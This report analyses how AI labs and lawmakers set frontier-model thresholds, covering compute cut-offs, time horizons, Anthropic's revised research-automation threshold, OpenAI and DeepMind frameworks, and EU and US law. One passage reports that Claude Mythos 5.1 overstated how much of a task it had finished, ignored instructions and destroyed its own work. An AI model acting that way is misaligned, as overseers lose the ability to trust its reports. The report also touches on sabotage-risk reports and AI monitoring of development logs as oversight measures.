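| 40 hours | 20 hours: probably adds Astra | 80 hours: Astra still unknown |
| 25% of projects | 20%: adds Astra | 30%: no change |
| 50% of projects | 40%: adds Fable 5.2 | 60%: no change |
| Unaided attack on protected systems | Any target: adds Opus 4.6 | Formal finding under a company threshold: drops Mythos Preview |

A modest error in a compute estimate would not change the result for a model far from a threshold. Grok 4 stays above 10^26 even if its estimate is four times too high, and DeepSeek-V3 stays below 10^25 unless its estimate is three times too low. But GPT-5's likely range is so close to both thresholds that a modest error could change either result.

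Halving or doubling the 8-hour cut-off mainly changes when the trigger fires. At 4 hours it would have fired on 19 December 2025, when METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. At 16 hours it would have fired on 8 May 2026 with Mythos Preview. Each doubling would have delayed the trigger by two to three months, close to METR's doubling time for recent models. Opus 4.6 is the exception because its verdict changes. It meets the 8-hour cut-off but not the 16-hour one, and its 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, includes both.

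Whether Astra crosses the 40-hour line depends on the extrapolation method. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. Astra scored 16 points more than GPT-5, whose horizon was 3.6 hours, which gives 3.6 × 2^(16/5) ≈ 33 hours. The uncertainty in GPT-5's horizon widens this estimate to 18–74 hours. Naam's projection for the same month was an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, and the corresponding 50% horizon would be well above 40. The first estimate is just below the line and the second is far above it, so a regulator would need a new measurement.

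Astra's 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index corresponds to 50 of the 240 projects, ten short of the 25% cut-off. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 points, enough to reach the cut-off. Fable 5.2 completed about 99 projects, 21 short of the 50% line, so chance is less likely to explain its verdict. The choice of judge could matter more than either shortfall. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge overrated recent models but ranked models in nearly the right order. A rule based on which model is ahead could therefore rely on such a judge more safely than a rule based on a fixed percentage.

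The autonomy yardstick flags different models depending on how the target is defined. In the replication tests, Opus 4.6 broke into deliberately vulnerable machines, so counting any target would add it and Qwen3.6-27B to the list. Requiring a formal finding under a company's own threshold, such as the one OpenAI made for Astra in early September 2026, would drop Mythos Preview and delay the first trigger by almost five months. Astra is the only model that all three versions flag.

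Fable 5.2 is an unclear case for a different reason. Anthropic says it can run loosely defined engineering work for days and direct more than a thousand helper agents, but this describes ordinary work. Many cybersecurity queries to the public version go to a less capable model, so that version may be unable to carry out an attack that the underlying model could. Anthropic also judged Mythos 5.1, which came after Mythos Preview, to be well below its human researchers in AI research, but that would not settle the matter because it is evidence from another field.

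### Missing values

Developers rarely disclose compute. Among the eight named models, outsiders can calculate the total only for DeepSeek-V3, using its developer's figures for size and training data. *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture and training data of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed, so outsiders can't do this simple calculation for those models either.

Companies sometimes partly disclose a model's training compute. According to Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell short of 10^26 FLOP and that its training bill was in the low tens of millions of dollars. A law with a threshold at 10^26 FLOP needs no more detail than that. A company could disclose whether each model is above the threshold without revealing its exact compute, though someone would still have to check the claim.

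METR has not published time horizons for some recent models because its staff is limited. In August 2026 its results page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without a value. METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models, and says it tends to prioritize evaluations that inform assessments of autonomy risks. The gaps differ between tests. GPT-5.5 had no time horizon, but the Center for AI Safety had scored it at 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

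Mythos Preview is missing from some results partly because Anthropic restricted access to it. The writer Benjamin Todd noted that Epoch AI had released no official index score for it. Outsiders believed it was in line with the trend, whereas Anthropic's internal version of the index suggested about six months of progress in 2.2 months. By either estimate, it was above the best model of a year earlier. But a law that relied on public scores would have had no score for the model, even though Anthropic had withheld it because of its cyber abilities.

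A legislator therefore has to decide what a missing value means. If it counts as below the cut-off, a 10^26 rule based on public figures would leave out Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Astra and Fable 5.2, and developers would have a reason not to publish their figures. If it counts as above, the rule would cover all four, along with any small developer that had never calculated its total. The second default is workable if developers can easily show that they are below the cut-off. A start-up could use its chip bills to show that it never bought enough computing time to reach 10^26. Proving that a model's time horizon is below 8 hours would be harder, because the developer would have to wait for an evaluator with a suitable set of tasks.

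## How AI companies' safety frameworks set and apply thresholds

AI companies also set thresholds for themselves in voluntary safety frameworks. The threshold for automating AI research has been the hardest to define. A model crosses it when it can replace the company's researchers or greatly speed up AI progress. The fear is that AI would then improve AI faster and faster, and other dangerous abilities would arrive before anyone had tests or safeguards ready.

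### Anthropic's thresholds since 2023

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a log of the changes. The table shows how the threshold for autonomy and research changed.

| Period | What a model had to do | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| From September 2023 | Show that it could replicate and adapt by itself, with tests built around tasks that take an expert 2–8 hours | Autonomy and task length |
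| From October 2024 | Significantly advance AI development; the older test became a checkpoint | Research ability |
| From March 2025 | Fully automate entry-level AI research or, at a higher level, dramatically speed up the scaling of AI | Share of one company's work; pace of progress |
| July 2026 version | Replace all of Anthropic's research staff at up to five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Share of one company's work; pace of progress |

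The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required the company to test its models every three months, spend 1% of compute on elicitation and keep a sixfold safety margin below the threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

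In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying the tests in advance. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be triggered too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Staff now had to make the case that a model was far enough from the threshold. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this left almost nothing defined in advance and left the review to a chief executive with a strong incentive to release models.

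The old numbers made lapses easier to detect. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four from the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, left out basic elicitation techniques in some tests, replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without amending the policy, and in one area had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. None of these lapses was serious, but Anthropic could find and report most of them because the policy contained numbers rather than a general duty to use good judgement.

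No existing test could directly measure whether a model had crossed the 2025 threshold, full automation of entry-level research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that this required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Most of its autonomy tests were saturated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the decision therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. With 16 respondents, one changed answer moves the result by 6 percentage points.

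Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it had already taken on much of the duty that crossing it would bring. That duty was to describe the most immediate risks from a model with harmful goals of its own and explain how the company had reduced them. When it launched Opus 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic promised to write sabotage risk reports for all clearly stronger models, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

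Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the entry-level threshold. A model that could do the job of every junior researcher but no senior one would have crossed the 2025 threshold, yet it would not meet the replacement test of July 2026.

The rewrite also weakened the consequences of crossing a threshold. Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its plans at the research-automation threshold include logging all critical AI development work and having AI search the logs for problems. The recommendations go further and include security strong enough to stop the best-resourced states from stealing a model. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't.

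Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a model that crosses the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Both conditions depend on information about competitors that Anthropic admits it will often lack.

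*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise its commitments and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar ones. But a company that breaks or withdraws a firm promise has to explain itself in public, and the new policy contains fewer firm promises.

### Replacing the staff or doubling the pace

A model can cross the July 2026 threshold in two ways. The first is by being able to replace Anthropic's "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, an AI doing the same job could cost up to $5 million. A model that could replace only 95% of these staff would not meet this test, however cheap it was.

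The second way is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which must meet three conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI ability to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Second, it must be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or chips, is a substantial cause of the doubling. Third, the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

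A footnote in the policy shows what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute, and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as useful. The combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, so the gain becomes 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. For any other yearly gain, the pace relative to normal is:

pace = ln(yearly gain) / ln(9)

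A gain of 18 gives 2.89 / 2.20 ≈ 1.3, so doubling the yearly gain speeds up progress by only about a third.

Doubling researchers' productivity less than doubles the pace of AI progress, because progress also depends on compute. Algorithms and compute each normally improve by a factor of 3 a year, for a combined gain of 9. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, for a gain of 81. Suppose AI makes every researcher twice as productive, and algorithms therefore improve by a factor of 9 a year. Compute still grows by a factor of 3, so the combined gain is 27, which is 1.5 times the normal pace. To reach 81 without faster growth in compute, algorithms would have to improve by a factor of 27 in a year, three times as fast as normal.

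Even this overstates the speedup, since a faster researcher still has to wait for experiments to run. If experiments take up half the time of a typical project, and AI makes the other half go four times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5 / 4 = 0.625 times as long as before, so algorithms improve 1 / 0.625 = 1.6 times as fast. Compute and algorithms contribute equally in this example, so the overall pace is (1 + 1.6) / 2 = 1.3 times normal.

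Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview show a similar gap. It asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with the model than with no AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold, but Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast. METR suspects that the fourfold figure was too high. The amount of code each engineer contributed per day had grown eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain. A threshold set at "double" would therefore be met if it measured code or self-reported productivity, but not if it measured estimated overall progress.

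### Two clarifications in 2026

Whether Mythos Preview crossed the threshold depended on whether the threshold referred to researchers' productivity or to AI progress. The February version of the policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, which the survey result would have satisfied. Anthropic ruled out that reading in a revision that took effect on 2 April 2026, five days before it published the Mythos Preview system card.

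The narrower reading is the more natural way to interpret "two years of progress in one", and the danger the threshold is meant to catch comes from the pace of AI progress, not from engineers getting more work done. But the timing looks convenient, and the company that chose this reading also benefited from it. A regulator would also have had to choose how to read the text, but would not have had a product waiting for release.

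Anthropic revised the threshold again on 8 July to address the case where progress stays constant, or even slows, but would have been far slower without AI. Suppose that new ideas become harder to find, and the yearly gain would have fallen from 9 to 3, but AI assistance keeps it at 9. AI has then more than doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It argues that the trend would probably continue rather than accelerate, as long as AI assistance and the growing difficulty of finding ideas kept offsetting each other.

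Excluding cases where AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown from other causes matches the purpose of the threshold, which Anthropic describes as detecting the start of dramatic self-improvement. But Anthropic reports something close to the excluded case. In the September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it calls its use of recent models a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress and sees no clear sign of a dramatic increase. The exclusion is also risky if the slowdown is temporary, because a large contribution from AI could go unnoticed while the overall rate stayed constant, then appear as a sudden acceleration once the slowdown ended.

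### How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic concluded on 1 September that Mythos 5.1 met neither test. It did not run its older automated research tasks on the model because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them, and it no longer gave the tasks much weight. If the policy had still tied the threshold to those tasks, recent models would have crossed it even though, by Anthropic's account, they could not replace its researchers.

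Anthropic instead gave the most weight to daily use. Its staff had worked with Mythos 5.1 extensively before its release and found that it often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them. It also exaggerated how much of a task it had finished, ignored important instructions, kept repeating actions that weren't working, and sometimes destroyed its own work. Anthropic found these weaknesses more modest than in some earlier models, but concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing its researchers, "especially relatively senior ones". The published card describes the faults only in general terms, without examples, so readers cannot judge how serious they were.

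Anthropic also has a test based on its own work, called CoBench. It gives a model a past snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents, and the model has to find the root cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against what the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and possibly much more.

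A score well below the 85% threshold is evidence that a model cannot replace the staff, but a score of 90% would not show that it can, because researchers also design experiments and choose what to work on. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models, gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased system called Model 2. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, so these scores understate the share of all such problems that the models can diagnose.

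On a slightly larger set of CoBench problems, Mythos 5.1 scored higher than Mythos 5 but a little lower than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may score lower because it runs shorter investigations. Anthropic's staff still found it somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work, so ranking the models strictly by CoBench score would have misidentified which one helped engineers more.

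**The capability index.** To measure the pace of progress, Anthropic uses its own version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Index score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30–165.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35–167.11 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20–169.00 |

*Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong analysis of the index, quotes Anthropic's earlier estimate that its best models had gained about 13.6 points a year up to Opus 4.6. At that rate, the top score would have risen about 3.1 points in the 84 days between the releases of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, or 6.3 points if the pace had doubled. It rose 2.5 points, which is consistent with Anthropic's view that progress had not accelerated further.

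One release is weak evidence, however. The interval for Mythos 5.1 spans 10.8 points, more than nine months of progress at the older rate. Anthropic calculates the interval by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the tests. Errors in the index probably affect neighbouring models in similar ways, so the gap between two models may be more certain than either score. But over 84 days, a doubled pace would add only about 3 points more than a normal one, and a few tests could account for that difference.

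The larger jump came earlier, when Mythos Preview scored well above the trend. Anthropic interprets this as a one-time upward shift in the whole trend line, because later Mythos models have exceeded the old line by a similar margin. Claude Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, scored only about 1 point above the old trend, which supports Anthropic's interpretation, though Opus is a different series of models.

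According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also believes that AI assistance did not cause the Mythos Preview jump. This matters because the acceleration test requires both a faster pace and a plausible link to automated research. A jump caused by AI assistance, unlike one caused by a larger training run, would have been a reason to expect more such jumps. Outsiders can see the jump in the index but not the evidence about its cause.

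### What METR found

METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks the models' research ability. METR also had ten working days to run its own tests.

Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 in a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models on similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 remained below expert level in tests that depend more on judgement, which covered open-ended research and evaluating philosophical and other conceptual arguments.

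METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not "fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It expected feedback in much of AI research to be slower, more expensive and sparser than in a typical test, so researchers must plan ahead and judge which experiments are worth running. It still expected the model to speed up researchers noticeably, probably by more than Mythos Preview had.

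METR's work gives Anthropic's finding limited support. METR said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. It did not examine how Anthropic converts productivity into progress, the step that turns a fourfold gain in productivity into a less than twofold gain in progress. METR also used one source that it could not disclose, so readers cannot fully reconstruct its reasoning.

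### The August report and Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models and actions up to 15 July, a week after the latest change to the threshold. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low but was less confident than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests had saturated and it saw early signs of possible acceleration. Anthropic left many of its leading indicators out of the public version because it considers them sensitive. It also warned that the indicators lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent change.

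The report describes the doubling as a possible early warning of disaster. In the worst case that Anthropic considers most relevant, AI would produce an effective gain of between 10^3 and 10^10 within a year. With the policy's baseline of 9, the formula above puts these gains at about 3 and 10 times the normal pace, so a doubling is not far below the lower end. If acceleration came quickly, the danger could follow the warning in less than the three to six months between Anthropic's regular reports.

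The strongest released model may be the wrong one to judge, because a company may use a stronger one internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses Model 2 internally and does not plan to release it. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index, or between one and two months of progress at the older rate, but 12.5 percentage points ahead on CoBench. A model that stays inside the company can accelerate research without having a system card. Anthropic's policy partly covers this case by requiring an analysis within 30 days once the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater research or sabotage risks.

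The threshold also mentions other fields where rapid progress could upset international security, such as energy, robotics and weapons. Anthropic's formal tests cover only AI research, where it expects current models to be strongest and measurement to be easiest. Mowshowitz notes that for robotics the August report relies on one interviewee, who estimated that AI had sped up research by 10%.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. This work is hard to count under a test of whether AI replaces people, because no one would have done it without the model. It is also hard to count under a test of whether AI speeds up AI progress, because it may not speed it up.

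The release came four days after METR published a separate assessment of how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) links to that assessment. The new system card again covers automated research, the index and METR's findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, discusses the card's treatment of automated research under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here". In September, Mowshowitz had still accepted that Claude could not replace all of Anthropic's researchers, but argued that it was more useful to ask how far it had come toward doing so.

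### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level, which requires stronger security, if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can improve AI by itself through fully automated research. OpenAI then has the same duty to halt development as at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

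The framework gives two signs of the Critical level. One is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The other is an improvement of one model generation, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. The framework's example is a generation every four weeks.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level once developers have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost.

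| Company and level | Replacement test | Speed test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All research staff, at up to five times the cost | Twice the normal pace, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI, High | None; every researcher gains the equivalent of a skilled assistant | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | A research agent better than human scientists | Five times the 2024 pace for several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | None | Substantially faster than historical rates |
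| Google DeepMind, automation | Any team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | None |

The same system could meet some of these thresholds and not others. If AI tripled the pace of progress and the trend was still rising, it would meet Anthropic's threshold and very probably Google DeepMind's acceleration level, but not OpenAI's speed test. A system that did all the research work at three times the cost of the staff would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google DeepMind's automation level. The phrase "any team" in the automation level is ambiguous. If it means at least one team, a model could reach that level long before it could replace everyone, but if it means every team, the level is close to Anthropic's threshold.

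OpenAI's published evidence on GPT-6 Astra resembles CoBench. OpenAI gave the model 41 real bugs from its own research, and Astra solved 32 (78.05%), which was below the score that OpenAI treats as an indication of the High level. Each bug is worth 2.4 percentage points, so a model just below that score could reach it by solving one or two more. If the bugs were a random sample of similar problems, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 points either way.

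The result also doesn't mean that Astra was better at research than Anthropic's Model 2, which scored 62.8% on CoBench. The bugs came from different companies, and Anthropic had removed problems that one of its own models already solved reliably. The two companies also set their thresholds for different purposes. OpenAI's threshold indicates a model as useful as a skilled assistant, while Anthropic's 85% is a minimum for replacing the whole staff.

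### Whether the Critical test fires too late

In May 2026 a critic on LessWrong argued that OpenAI's Critical test for self-improvement would be triggered too late, and proposed a limit on time horizon instead. The test is slow because it requires faster progress to last "several months". If that means three, OpenAI would have made about 15 months' worth of progress, at the 2024 pace, in those three months before the test was met. By then the newest models could already be helping to build their successors, and a halt would start from a much more dangerous point. A time-horizon limit could be triggered before any acceleration showed up.

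OpenAI's other sign of Critical capability can be met earlier, because a research agent better than human scientists would count as Critical even before it had sped anything up. But OpenAI would have to recognise such an agent, which is hard when the tests are saturated and the missing skill is judgement. The second sign therefore only partly answers the criticism.

The better reply is that the proposed replacement, a limit on time horizons, would probably halt development because of models that could not automate research. Time horizons mostly reflect tasks with clear, quick feedback, not the choice of experiments. METR found Mythos 5.1 strongest on tasks with such feedback, but the model was below expert level at choosing experiments. The exact date of the halt would also depend on disputed measurements.

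That objection is strong against using a horizon limit as a trigger for stopping development, but much weaker against using it as an alarm. A model that passed a set horizon could prompt closer monitoring or an outside review, and a false alarm would do little harm. Anthropic's policy leaves room for this, suggesting that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding duties.

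### Judgement instead of numbers

A threshold based on broad judgement is harder to game than one based on a single test, because a developer would struggle to make a model seem useless to hundreds of employees who rely on it every day. Judgement also lets a company ignore a saturated test and consider weaknesses that no benchmark covers, such as a tendency to claim that unfinished work is complete.

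But the company being judged now chooses and weighs the evidence, and it can change the criteria. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the risk report and decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board approves changes to the policy. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find another way around it. Mowshowitz also expects the leading companies to act if a model seemed dangerous without technically crossing one, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions so far.

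If both predictions are right, the thresholds constrain very little, and safety depends on who runs the company. Mowshowitz would allow companies to relax a rule if they have good evidence for doing so, but would require much stronger evidence when a model is about to cross it.

Outside review could restore some of the lost discipline. METR's May 2026 reviews are an encouraging example. METR (2026) assessed the research section of Anthropic's February report in the form it first received, then the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It published both reviews and recommended that readers use the first. Readers could therefore compare METR's original objections with Anthropic's response. Anthropic also shares the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version seems misleading.

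The policy requires a full outside review only when Anthropic has both concluded that a model crosses the research-automation threshold and removed important information from the public report. Anthropic needs no such review to conclude that no model crosses the threshold, although that is the conclusion a company has the most incentive to reach in error. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request a review in any case. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the Trust had not requested one for the August report. Anthropic could close this gap by requiring a review whenever it can no longer confidently rule out that a model crosses the threshold, a point it said it was approaching with Opus 4.6.

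## How laws in the European Union and the United States define covered models

Most laws and bills on frontier AI start from training compute because legislators prefer a number that developers can calculate for themselves. Legislatures cannot revise a threshold as quickly as Anthropic, which reworded its own five days before publishing a system card, and a company that disagrees with a regulator's reading of a law can go to court. In the European Union, exceeding the compute threshold creates a presumption that a model is covered, which the developer can contest and the regulator can bypass. Laws and bills in the United States usually define covered models by the threshold itself, then use the developer's revenue to determine how heavy its duties are.

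### The European presumption

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest rules on models for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This sets a capability threshold relative to the frontier, but the article specifies neither a benchmark nor how close a model must be to the leading one.

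Few developers could apply that test with confidence, so Article 51 adds a compute threshold. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

To rebut the presumption, Maldonado explains, the developer has to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. A company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model no better than GPT-4 could easily show this in 2026. But because the threshold is relative, the developer of a new model as good at cyberattacks as GPT-6 Astra could make the same argument once more capable models had been released.

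The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25 FLOP. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the number of registered users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The annex does not weight the criteria, so a developer cannot calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate its model.

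Article 51(3) allows the Commission to amend the compute figure and add benchmarks as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can raise or lower the figure without new legislation, although the European Parliament or the member states can object.

The developer of a model in the top class must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that developers of other general-purpose models, starting at about 10^23 FLOP, need only provide technical documentation and a copyright policy. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026.

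### How a placeholder became the American standard

The main definition in President Biden's 2023 executive order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. The order required the Department of Commerce to turn this definition into technical conditions. Until the department did so, a second definition applied, and developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

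*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper by the research group LawAI, gives part of the reason for that number. The most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less, so the capabilities of a model above 10^26 were unknown. By that reasoning, the threshold should have risen once developers passed it in early 2025. Instead, the placeholder remained in use after the order ended and became the basis of state law.

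California's SB 1047 was the first major attempt to define covered models. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test would have covered efficient models trained with less compute, including sufficiently capable distilled models.

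After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the performance test with a cost test. A model now had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train at market prices. This narrowed the definition, whereas the performance test had widened it by covering any model that met either that test or the compute threshold.

Falling chip prices would have narrowed the definition further. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, so $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26. If prices halved, it would buy 2.9 × 10^26, and models trained for less than $100 million would not be covered. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold.

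The final bill also had a separate rule for fine-tuning. A fine-tuned version of a covered model was itself covered only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. This kept thousands of small adaptations out of scope.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which also sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and has no performance test. His objection therefore applies to SB 53 too, although its duties are lighter, so covering a model unnecessarily burdens the developer less.

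### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 applies to foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. It counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with that of the original training run, so a developer cannot avoid coverage by stopping pre-training early. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the law uses revenue only to identify "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

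A developer below the $500 million threshold must still publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model, covering the model's intended uses and restrictions, among other things. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A large developer must also publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk.

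New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 now use largely the same definitions. Both shorten the ordinary deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, and Illinois requires large developers to hire outside auditors. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists all three states as having enacted their laws.

The definition shared by the state laws leaves out specialist models. A protein-design model trained on a narrow data set is not a foundation model under that definition, so even a very large one could fall outside the laws. The laws also have no equivalent of the lower threshold that Biden's order set for biology models.

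The number of developers the state laws cover is also uncertain, because most developers do not disclose their compute. In May 2026, CSIS found only three models above 10^26 operations in Epoch AI's public estimates, two from xAI and one from OpenAI.

### What New York removed

An earlier version of RAISE would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would also have covered some smaller models, because it included those that a developer had distilled from one of these at a compute cost of at least $5 million. The amendments of March 2026 removed both the cost test and the rule on distillation.

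CSIS thinks the rule on distillation was a response to DeepSeek's cheap R1 model. It suggests that legislators dropped the rule because they realised that other techniques could also produce small but powerful models. This inference about their motives only partly explains the change, because legislators could have broadened the rule to cover those techniques. A wish to match California fits the outcome better, since Maldonado reports that the amendments replaced New York's wording with California's. A common definition also spares companies from classifying each model separately in each state.

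Deleting the cost test broadened New York's law, which covers a model above 10^26 operations even if cheap chips bring its cost below $100 million. The deletion of the distillation rule narrowed the law by excluding models below 10^26 operations, however much they learned from a larger one.

New York's old rule would also have missed some distilled models. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million, the old threshold, buys about 7 × 10^24 operations. The student model in the earlier example took about 10^24 operations and would have cost about $700,000, too little to be covered. New York therefore gave up coverage of only the more expensive distilled models.

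Maldonado lists other ways to shrink a model, such as pruning, which removes some of its parameters. The law might treat these methods differently. A pruned model is a modified version of the original, so the original training compute arguably still counts towards its total. A student model trained from scratch on a teacher's answers is a new model, and its total does not include the compute used to train the teacher. Two small models with the same abilities could then have different legal status because of how their developers made them.

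The wording creates the opposite problem for fine-tuning. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^22. If the original training counts, the company has produced a frontier model using very little compute of its own. SB 1047 avoided this by setting a separate threshold for fine-tuning, and the European Commission avoids it by exempting companies that add no more than a third of the original compute. The newer American definitions include no such threshold. A court could read them as counting only the developer's own compute, but then a company could split training between two firms to stay below the threshold.

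### The federal proposals

Congress has enacted none of the five federal proposals that address which models to cover. The oldest is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme to deploy such a system.

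Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft for the U.S. House of Representatives, in June 2026. It keeps the 10^26 compute threshold but counts a company as a frontier developer only if the company and its affiliates had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million is a large frontier developer, which must publish a safety framework and submit to audits by licensed outside auditors.

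The $50 million revenue test protects small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of what a laboratory can build. A start-up can raise billions from investors and train a very large model before it sells anything. Under the draft, it would have none of a frontier developer's duties.

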